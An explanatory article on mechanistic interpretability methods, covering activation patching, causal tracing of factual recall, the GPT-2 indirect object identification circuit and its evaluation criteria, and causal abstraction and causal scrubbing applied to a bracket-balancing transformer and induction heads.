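Patching can only locate what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Swapping in activations from an Italian translation would instead locate the parts that handle the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which property to recall.

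Random noise doesn't correspond to any such contrast. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLPs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with replacement. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

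Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. In a different task, some attention heads in GPT-2 small normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they split it between two names, 26% to 21%, and restoring the components that normally guide them didn't fix this. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are false. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists.

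The measure of success matters as well. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, and d is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Then

probability of "Paris" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A component that adds 2 to d raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points if d starts at −6, but by 46 points if d starts at −1. So the same contribution can look negligible or decisive on a map of probabilities, depending on what else the researcher has restored.

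This affects one of the main claims about facts, that the last subject token is special. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject and measured probability, the MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens. The ratio was only 1.22 when they measured logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference.

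Both pairs of researchers generally prefer the logit difference, but it can mislead too. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the logit for "Rome" and so seem to favour "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately and computing several measures. (Patching only one direction within a layer carries a further risk, which comes up with two-digit addition.)

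Restoring several layers at once also produces a higher peak effect than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda tried windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs, and the peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from the summed effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, Meng and colleagues restored MLPs in groups of ten layers, so their MLP results don't show that any one layer holds a fact.

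### Factual recall in newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the broad outline of this account but casts doubt on its details. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four show an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site dominated by attention. The early peak is weaker in the masked diffusion models, even for facts they predict with equal confidence, so their recall seems to be more spread out.

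Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found a larger difference. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs had the main effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. They then restored a clean state but left some layers corrupted, choosing those where the effects were most concentrated. In one Qwen model, corrupting the attention layers reduced the restored effect by 8%, while corrupting the MLPs reduced it by 84%.

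Choe and colleagues think that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other routes. To block it more thoroughly, they set the output of five consecutive layers to zero, and this time early attention did matter in the Qwen models. They conclude that these models store facts more in attention than in MLPs, but the evidence seems too mixed to support that. In the last experiment, they counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject, not whether it gave the right answer, and the MLPs still seem important, given the 84% figure. An early attention layer may also just be combining the several tokens of the subject's name before any recall takes place.

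Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give the most detailed revision in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They took 2,000 facts that each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, completed correctly, and looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer whose activation for "Angela Merkel" they could copy into all later layers without losing the answer "German". Across the facts, this layer was on average 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. They then searched for layers they could skip, giving those layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates so that they could contribute nothing about Merkel.

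Most facts needed several layers. The average route had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial encoding. Routes skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. When the researchers allowed routes to end later, they found a different, longer route through deeper layers for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen.

In the same experiments, Llama's finished representation of the subject was almost always necessary for the correct answer, but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues let the model build this representation as usual and then overwrote it with activations for the other person, the correct answer disappeared in 99.5% of cases. When they supplied only the finished representation to the later layers and replaced everything before it, the model still failed in 44.5% of cases, because other tokens had also drawn on earlier versions of the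 representation.

Hochman and colleagues use these routes to explain Hase's result. Recall requires several transformations of the subject, so an edit might succeed by interfering with one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is plausible, but they did not test it by editing. Their own finding of alternative routes also gives some reason to doubt it, since a layer that one route needs may be dispensable if the model can use another. They acknowledge that they don't know whether a model ever uses the alternatives in an ordinary run. Their search could have missed routes, because it always skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

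All of these maps cover a single pass through the network, in which the model has to produce the answer as its next word. But *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models that reason in writing often write down related facts before answering. With its reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled answers considerably better when given a list of these facts than when given meaningless text of similar length, so the facts themselves help. A map of one pass would leave out the part of recall that depends on what the model has already written.

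## Choosing the right name in GPT-2: faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Causal tracing maps the places in a model where a fact matters, but it doesn't explain how the computation gets from one to the next. A circuit is supposed to explain that. It is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of one behaviour, along with an account of what each part contributes. The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The paper also proposed three tests for such explanations, and reported that its own circuit failed the hardest version of one of them.

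### The task and the heads that perform it

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

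A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
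| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by a different route, through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the end of the text, use that signal to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the text, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
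| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

### Tracing the route backwards

Ordinary activation patching can't tell whether a head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests one route at a time. It needs a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", in which no name repeats. To test the direct route from a head h to a later part r of the network, the researcher does the following:

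1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give h its output from the second sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. The MLPs run as usual.
3. Record what reaches r in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, supply r with the recorded values, and let everything after r respond.

Because step 2 freezes the other heads, any change at r must have reached it without passing through them. If the logit difference falls sharply in step 4, the route from h to r matters for the answer.

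The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had large direct effects in favour of the correct name. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to that name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated from each head's weights which tokens it would promote if it attended only to a given name. The given name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

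Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from all four to the name movers at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Tracing back one more step, they found the duplicate token and induction heads. The labels for these earlier groups are less certain than "name mover", because they did not have time for some of the checks on them.

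The three-step algorithm doesn't specify how the S-inhibition heads indicate which name to avoid. They might pass on the name "John", or they might pass on its position. To separate the two, the researchers built sentences that changed one signal and kept the other, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. This gave the following logit differences:

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
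|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99n. Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted name. So the heads mostly pass on where the first "John" is, and the name itself matters less than half as much. The narrative "The model crosses out John" would have been accurate whichever signal the model mainly used, and finding out which one required an intervention.

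### Heads that take over when others fail

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if the name movers produced the answer. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. The negative name movers also reduced the correct name's advantage by less than before, and one began to increase it.

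The researchers included the eight strongest new contributors in the circuit as backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others do various things, such as attending equally to both names.

This compensation is called self-repair. Unlike in the OR circuit in the last section, the second route is mostly idle until the first one fails. Ablation therefore removes a component and can also change what the remaining components do. Path patching gives a better idea of the name movers' role in an ordinary run, because it freezes the heads that would otherwise compensate.

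GPT-2 developed backup components for this task without being explicitly trained to. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some activations and so may favor networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

### Three criteria for a circuit

The backup heads also showed that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit parts that the model is able to use. Wang and colleagues wanted criteria that would detect this. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in C run normally and every other head is ablated, so F(M) is 3.56. C \ K means the circuit with the heads in K removed. The criteria are:

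- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, and gives a logit difference of 3 if either is working and 0 if neither is. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since it scores 3, as the full model does. But if we remove K = {A} from both, the circuit has no heads left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 3. This gap shows that the circuit is incomplete because it omits B.

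The same example explains why minimality involves a set K. In the circuit made up of A and B, removing B alone changes nothing, so a simpler test would call B unnecessary, and would say the same of A. Once A is gone, however, removing B takes the score from 3 to 0. Both heads therefore count as necessary. (Other researchers measure completeness differently, as a later section explains.)

Checking completeness in full takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and for each one the researcher has to run both the circuit and the model on a large sample of sentences. At one second per subset, this would take more than two years. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, then whole groups such as all the name movers, and finally a greedy search that built up a damaging subset one head at a time.

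### How the circuit scored

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference |
| Completeness, random subsets and whole groups | Small gaps |
| Completeness, greedy search | Gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference |
| Minimality | Every head makes a difference of at least 1% of the model's logit difference |

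(The two 87% figures match by coincidence.) The circuit failed one test, the greedy search. For some choices of K, the damaged circuit and the equally damaged model differ by almost as much as the whole effect the circuit was meant to explain. One set the search found contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because such sets mix heads from several groups, Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacks.

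The circuit passes the minimality test, but the standard is low. With a suitable set K removed, also removing either of the two weakest backup heads lowers the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Faithfulness is the least informative of the three criteria. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit with no backup heads, no negative name movers and only some of the duplicate token and induction heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its faithfulness gap is smaller, at only 0.1. This is probably because it leaves out the negative name movers, since removing both of them from the full circuit gives a logit difference of 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. Faithfulness compares only the overall logit differences of the circuit and the model, so a circuit can score well if the effects of the helpful and harmful heads it omits cancel out. Tests that removed random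 subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Wang and colleagues also left every MLP running for all of these scores. When they removed all the MLPs except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The circuit therefore consists of 26 heads plus a set of MLPs whose role nobody had explained.

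The explanation did make a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

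### Other ablations and statistical tests

The 87% faithfulness score depends on what replaces the heads outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced each of those heads' outputs with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The original sentences always repeat a name, so an average over them would still have carried that information. The score therefore measures how well the 26 heads perform when the other heads supply the sentence's grammar but no information about repetition.

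In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices, including apparently minor ones such as whether the experimenter removes whole heads or only the connections between them. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. Two circuits' scores are therefore comparable only if researchers tested both the same way.

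Wang and colleagues did not specify in advance what score would count as a failure. Claudia Shi and colleagues addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) by turning criteria like these into statistical tests. One test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better than the other on a randomly chosen prompt. A circuit would fail if its average matched the model's only because it did much better on a few prompts and slightly worse on all the rest. Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a network by hand met the ideal criteria, while those they had discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

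### One task, several circuits

Wang and colleagues averaged over all 15 templates, with the repeated name first in half of the sentences. Averaging is reasonable if the model handles every sentence the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. Their automated method uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and they kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. On their scale, the full model scores 1, and a model whose connections all carry values from an altered prompt scores 0. Scores can fall outside this range.

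They began by deliberately mixing two tasks. In GPT-2 small, these were choosing the right name and continuing a repeated sequence of words:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on names | Score on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit does poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Almost all of its connections also appear in the single-task circuits, 39% only in the one for names, 32% only in the one for sequences and 27% in both. The mixed circuit's scores alone give no reason to suspect that it contains two mechanisms, because a circuit's faithfulness score falls when parts are missing but not when it includes parts that only some of the prompts need. Larger models showed the same pattern with most pairs of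 tasks, although two pairs did not show it under a cruder method of estimating importance.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on related variants of the same task. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. The counts of pairs were:

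| | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Name task, three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, and none of the seven name-task pairs in GPT-2 small does. Even the order of the names matters. The circuit for sentences that begin "When Mary and John" scores 0.52 on sentences that begin "When John and Mary", while the circuit for the latter scores 0.85. The "When John and Mary" circuit does almost as well on "When Mary and John" sentences as their own circuit does (0.55 against 0.59).

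In GPT-2 small, ordinary names and labels such as "Person X" are the only pair of variants where neither circuit transfers to the other. The circuit for names scores 0.56 on labels, where the labels' own circuit scores 0.83, and the circuit for labels scores 0.60 on names, where the names' own circuit scores 0.73. The failures are partial, since each circuit still reproduces more than half of the effect. The two circuits share 30% of their combined connections, compared with about 3% for two random sets of the same size and 58% for two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant. This looks more like one mechanism with some interchangeable parts than two unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested circuits from their own automated method, so the results don't show how Wang's 26 heads would do on each variant.

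*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different scoring method. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and prompts from different templates activated different circuits, including on the name task in GPT-2 small. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

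This seems too pessimistic, since endless phrasings could still share a limited number of circuits. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups. Two circuits and a rule for when each applies would be a good explanation. Rai and colleagues propose a similar approach, which sorts prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits. The sorting separated the variants well in most of the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, but in the other cases it was not consistently better than random grouping.

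### A circuit with 189 heads

By November 2026 researchers were applying Wang's criteria to larger models and harder tasks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how a model learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt might contain a dozen short reviews, each labelled "foo" if favourable or "bar" if unfavourable, followed by a new review for the model to label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model must work out their meaning from the prompt alone.

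Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 attention heads. According to Gao and Gao, heads in the middle layers write the type of each review into the activations at the label that follows it. Each label's position works like an entry in a lookup table, with the type of review as the key and the label as the content. When the model reaches the new review, about ninety "reader" heads find the entries with the matching type and copy their labels. A signal that some label has appeared more than once switches this lookup on. Other heads, called brakes, make the most recent label a less likely output, much as the negative name movers do with a name.

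To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the rest with their outputs on another prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads kept | Margin, labels like "foo" and "bar" | Margin, labels like "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
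| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao report that the circuit with 79 heads has about 60% of the intact model's margin, although the figure is closer to half for "foo" and "bar" in this version of the test. They found the other 110 heads by removing heads one at a time on prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, the circuit has more than twice the intact model's margin.

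They take this as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. By Wang's formula, however, the 189-head circuit is less faithful than the 79-head one. Its margin for "foo" and "bar" differs from the model's by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit. The larger circuit's margin is higher than the model's because many of the discarded heads reduce the margin. The 189 heads are more than enough to find the right label, but they don't explain why the intact model is much less confident in it.

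The test was also easier than Wang's in one respect, because Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the last position in the prompt. The model therefore built its lookup table with every head intact, and the scores cover only how it reads the table. They used separate patching experiments to support their account of how the model builds the table. They did not compare the circuit and the model after removing subsets of heads from both. 189 heads have about 8 × 10⁵⁶ subsets, so even a large sample would cover almost none of them.

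Minimality raises a different difficulty, because no single head matters much. Removing the most important one lowers the margin by only 0.14, while removing 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74. Gao and Gao explain this with a bound. If the heads' direct contributions add up to a margin of M and none contributes more than β, at least M/β heads must take part. They measured a β of about 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and a search for one head that picks the label would fail. They acknowledge that they did not run Wang's version of the minimality test, in which a head can count as necessary once others have been removed.

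### Why a good score is not yet a causal argument

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object to how researchers use all of these scores. A score records the result of an intervention. Concluding from it that "these heads are how the model chooses the name" requires further assumptions, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. They list three for the name circuit: the circuit includes every causal route, patching does not activate dormant routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. They want papers to number such assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

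An experimenter can set an activation exactly, so the effect of an ablation hardly depends on assumptions, but the claim about mechanism that researchers usually draw from it does. For example, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, but it is wrong to infer that they are unimportant, because the second assumption fails.

Lin and Liu are less fair to Wang and colleagues. They describe the study as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26. They also write that the possibility of parallel routes was never addressed, but Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and designed the completeness criterion to detect such routes. Wang and colleagues did not, however, state at the outset which assumptions the causal claim needed.

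To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu audited 10 well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions. Five used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so. They chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

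A larger audit of 30 papers used two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue. It again found no dedicated sections, but this is almost no evidence that the papers lack them, because nobody would expect an abstract to contain one. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only a little more often than chance would predict on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

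The recommendation doesn't depend on the audit, and a mistake Gao and Gao found in their own work shows how following it could help. Their faithfulness test assumes that the replacement values contain no information about the right answer. In an early version, the values came from the same reviews with a different pair of invented labels, so they still reflected which reviews belonged together. With those values, the 79 heads appeared to exceed the intact model's margin on "foo" and "bar" by 0.49, but with properly matched replacements they fell 0.28 short.

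## Balanced brackets: turning a description into a testable hypothesis

The name circuit scored 87% for faithfulness, and it would have scored the same if Wang and colleagues had labelled its 26 heads differently. Keeping some heads and ablating the rest tests which heads matter, but not what information each one carries. To test the descriptions as well, a researcher has to use them to predict what should happen when a specific part of the network is given the value it would have on another specific input.

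### A network that adds three numbers

A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers x, y and z, using three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Someone might describe it by saying that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. As an algorithm, that is

S = x + y

output = S + z

Suppose someone claims that L3 carries the partial sum S, L1 carries z, and L2 does nothing. Correct answers can't confirm this, because other ways of adding give the same totals.

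On [1, 3, 5] the partial sum is 4 and the output is 9. On [4, 5, 6] the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on [1, 3, 5] but replace the partial sum with the 9 from the [4, 5, 6] run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. We then make the matching change in the network by copying L3's activation on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result. We don't need to know how L3 encodes a 9, because we copy whatever it produced.

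Other simple descriptions of L3 predict other outputs:

| What L3 contributes to the total | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The second and third numbers | 12 |
| The first and third numbers | 13 |
| The first and second numbers | 14 |
| All three numbers | 15 |

An output of 14 fits only one row. An output of 12 would refute the claim but leave two alternatives. A swap between other inputs could distinguish them.

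### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They point out that we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we have all its weights, but we lack a simpler description that is still faithful to those facts.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* gives a simplified definition. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. An alignment map matches each variable of H with a part of L, and a function τ translates that part's activations into values of the variable. If i is an intervention on the network, τ(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every i,

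τ(all values in L after i) = all values in H after τ(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the change and then running the algorithm. τ must leave the output value unchanged. Otherwise, a researcher could translate every output into the same number, leaving nothing to explain.

The definition covers every possible intervention and every variable, which is usually too much to check. Researchers therefore tend to compare only the outputs, on a sample of swaps:

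interchange intervention accuracy = the share of random swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output

If the three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so we could test every swap of L3. The claim about S is right if the score is 100%. A neuron with no effect on the output would still score 6.7%, because that is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. A neuron carrying only the first number would score 10%.

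A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score poorly on this measure, as the Stanford post notes. A low score may also mean only that the researcher tested the wrong neuron, and a large network has far too many possible alignments to test them all. Researchers use probes to find promising candidates, or they train the alignment map itself, though training the map can produce a high score for the wrong reason, as the two-digit addition example will show. They can also train the network on the swaps as well as on ordinary examples, so that it acquires the algorithm's structure.

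### How a small transformer checks brackets

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called causal scrubbing. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The transformer classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It is right on 99.99% of random sequences.

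The researchers already had an informal account of how it does this. Start at height zero and read the brackets from right to left, going up one at each ")" and down one at each "(". The brackets balance if the sequence passes two tests:

- Count test: the height ends at zero.
- Horizon test: the height never drops below zero.

The sequence "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test at the first step, while "())" fails only the count test.

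The transformer seems to track proportions instead of heights. Let pᵢ be the proportion of opening brackets from position i to the end. The count test then becomes p₁ = ½, and the horizon test becomes pᵢ ≤ ½ at every position. According to the account, a head in the first layer computes these proportions by attending about equally to position i and everything after it. For each opening bracket it writes a list of numbers v, and for each closing bracket almost exactly the opposite, −v. The average is

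pᵢv + (1 − pᵢ)(−v) = (2pᵢ − 1)v

which is zero when half of the brackets are opening ones. MLPs turn the proportions into test results. Two later heads, the count heads, carry the result of the count test to the position where the transformer gives its answer. A third, the horizon head, checks that the horizon test succeeded everywhere.

### From an account to a set of permitted swaps

To make the account testable, Chan and colleagues write a hypothesis as a graph G of the network's computation, a smaller graph I of the account, and a correspondence c that matches each node of I with a node of G. In their first version, I has one node for the count test, one for the horizon test, and one that requires both tests to succeed. The correspondence matches the count test with the count heads and the horizon test with the horizon head. Anything in G that isn't matched with a node of I is supposed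 to be irrelevant.

The hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a head carries only the result of the count test, its output on any sequence should work as well as its output on any other sequence with the same result. An irrelevant activation could come from any sequence at all. Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random. For the balanced sequence "(())", it might do the following:

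1. Take the first count head's output from "()()", which passes the count test.
2. Take the second count head's output from ")(", which also passes it.
3. Take the horizon head's output from "())", which passes the horizon test.
4. Take everything else that feeds directly into the answer from a random sequence, such as "(((".
5. Compute the transformer's answer and compare it with the correct answer for "(())".

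If the account is right, the transformer should still output "balanced" even though it never processes "(())" itself. To make such mixtures possible, the researchers treat each route through the network as if it had its own copy of the input.

As in other resample ablations, every replacement is a value that the network really produces, which a zero might not be.

The result is a loss, which for one sequence is −ln(the probability given to the correct answer). They then convert the average loss to a percentage:

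loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

The shuffled loss comes from pairing the transformer's outputs with the correct answers for other, randomly chosen sequences. It represents the hypothesis that nothing in the network matters.

### What the bracket tests found

| Account tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact transformer | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
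| Outputs shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A: count heads and horizon head, as above | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: A, but count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: B, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| D: B, plus a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: D, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: C and E together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

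The example above shows a mistake in Account A. The sequence ")(" has equal numbers of each bracket, but the count heads treat it as unbalanced because it starts with a closing bracket. Substituting their output on ")(" therefore pushes the transformer towards the wrong answer for "(())". Account B corrects this, and the loss on balanced sequences falls from 1.31 to 0.65. The mistake was hard to detect from a score of 88%. The researchers note that a wrong feature can score well if it usually agrees with the right one.

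Account C adds that the count heads depend only on the first bracket and on what the proportion head writes there along the direction v. It recovers 88%. As a control, the researchers took an earlier form of C, which also recovered 88%, and replaced the proportion head's output with its output on a random sequence. This still recovered 84%. The drop is evidence that the head matters, but most of the 88% does not depend on it.

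Account D is harder on the hypothesis, because it draws a separate replacement for each position. The horizon head reacts to a failure anywhere, so one misleading replacement out of 40 can spoil the answer. The researchers traced part of the problem to the proportion head, which also attends a little to earlier brackets. They replaced pᵢ with

b × (proportion before i) + (1 − b) × (proportion from i onwards)

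where b is the share of attention on earlier brackets. The corrected test still gives the right answers, and they proved it. In a sequence that passes the count test, the two parts average to exactly ½ when weighted by length. The head gives the earlier part less weight than its length would, so its average lies on the same side of ½ as the later part's proportion. If the sequence fails the count test, the horizon result doesn't matter. Using the corrected proportion raised the score from 77% to 84%.

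Account F covers the most steps and scores lowest. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses for C and E. One omission may be a head in the middle layer that detects some horizon failures and passes this information to a count head. This would help explain why one count head signalled "unbalanced" for about half of the sequences that failed only the horizon test.

The percentages sound better than they are. About 26% of the test sequences balance. A program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, which counts as 87% recovered, well above the 72% for account F. The percentages come out high because the transformer is so confident that shuffling its answers produces an enormous loss. The team later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They replied that the scrubbed transformer stays extremely confident,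 so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and that they would expect it to beat the constant program if someone rescaled its outputs. The accuracies partly support this, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time and account F is right 82% of the time. Still, comparing one account with another is more informative here than any single percentage.

### Induction heads

The team also used a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs to test the standard explanation of how induction heads find the right earlier token. For example, when a text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". According to this explanation, a head in the first layer records at the earlier "ley" that the previous token was "urs", and the induction head uses that record to find the earlier "ley".

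An attention head has three inputs, which *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests separately. The query determines what the head looks for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values are what it copies. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens chosen because induction should help there. The table shows how much of that increase each account avoided:

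| Account | Query | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds first-layer heads' average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens to query and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats some of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

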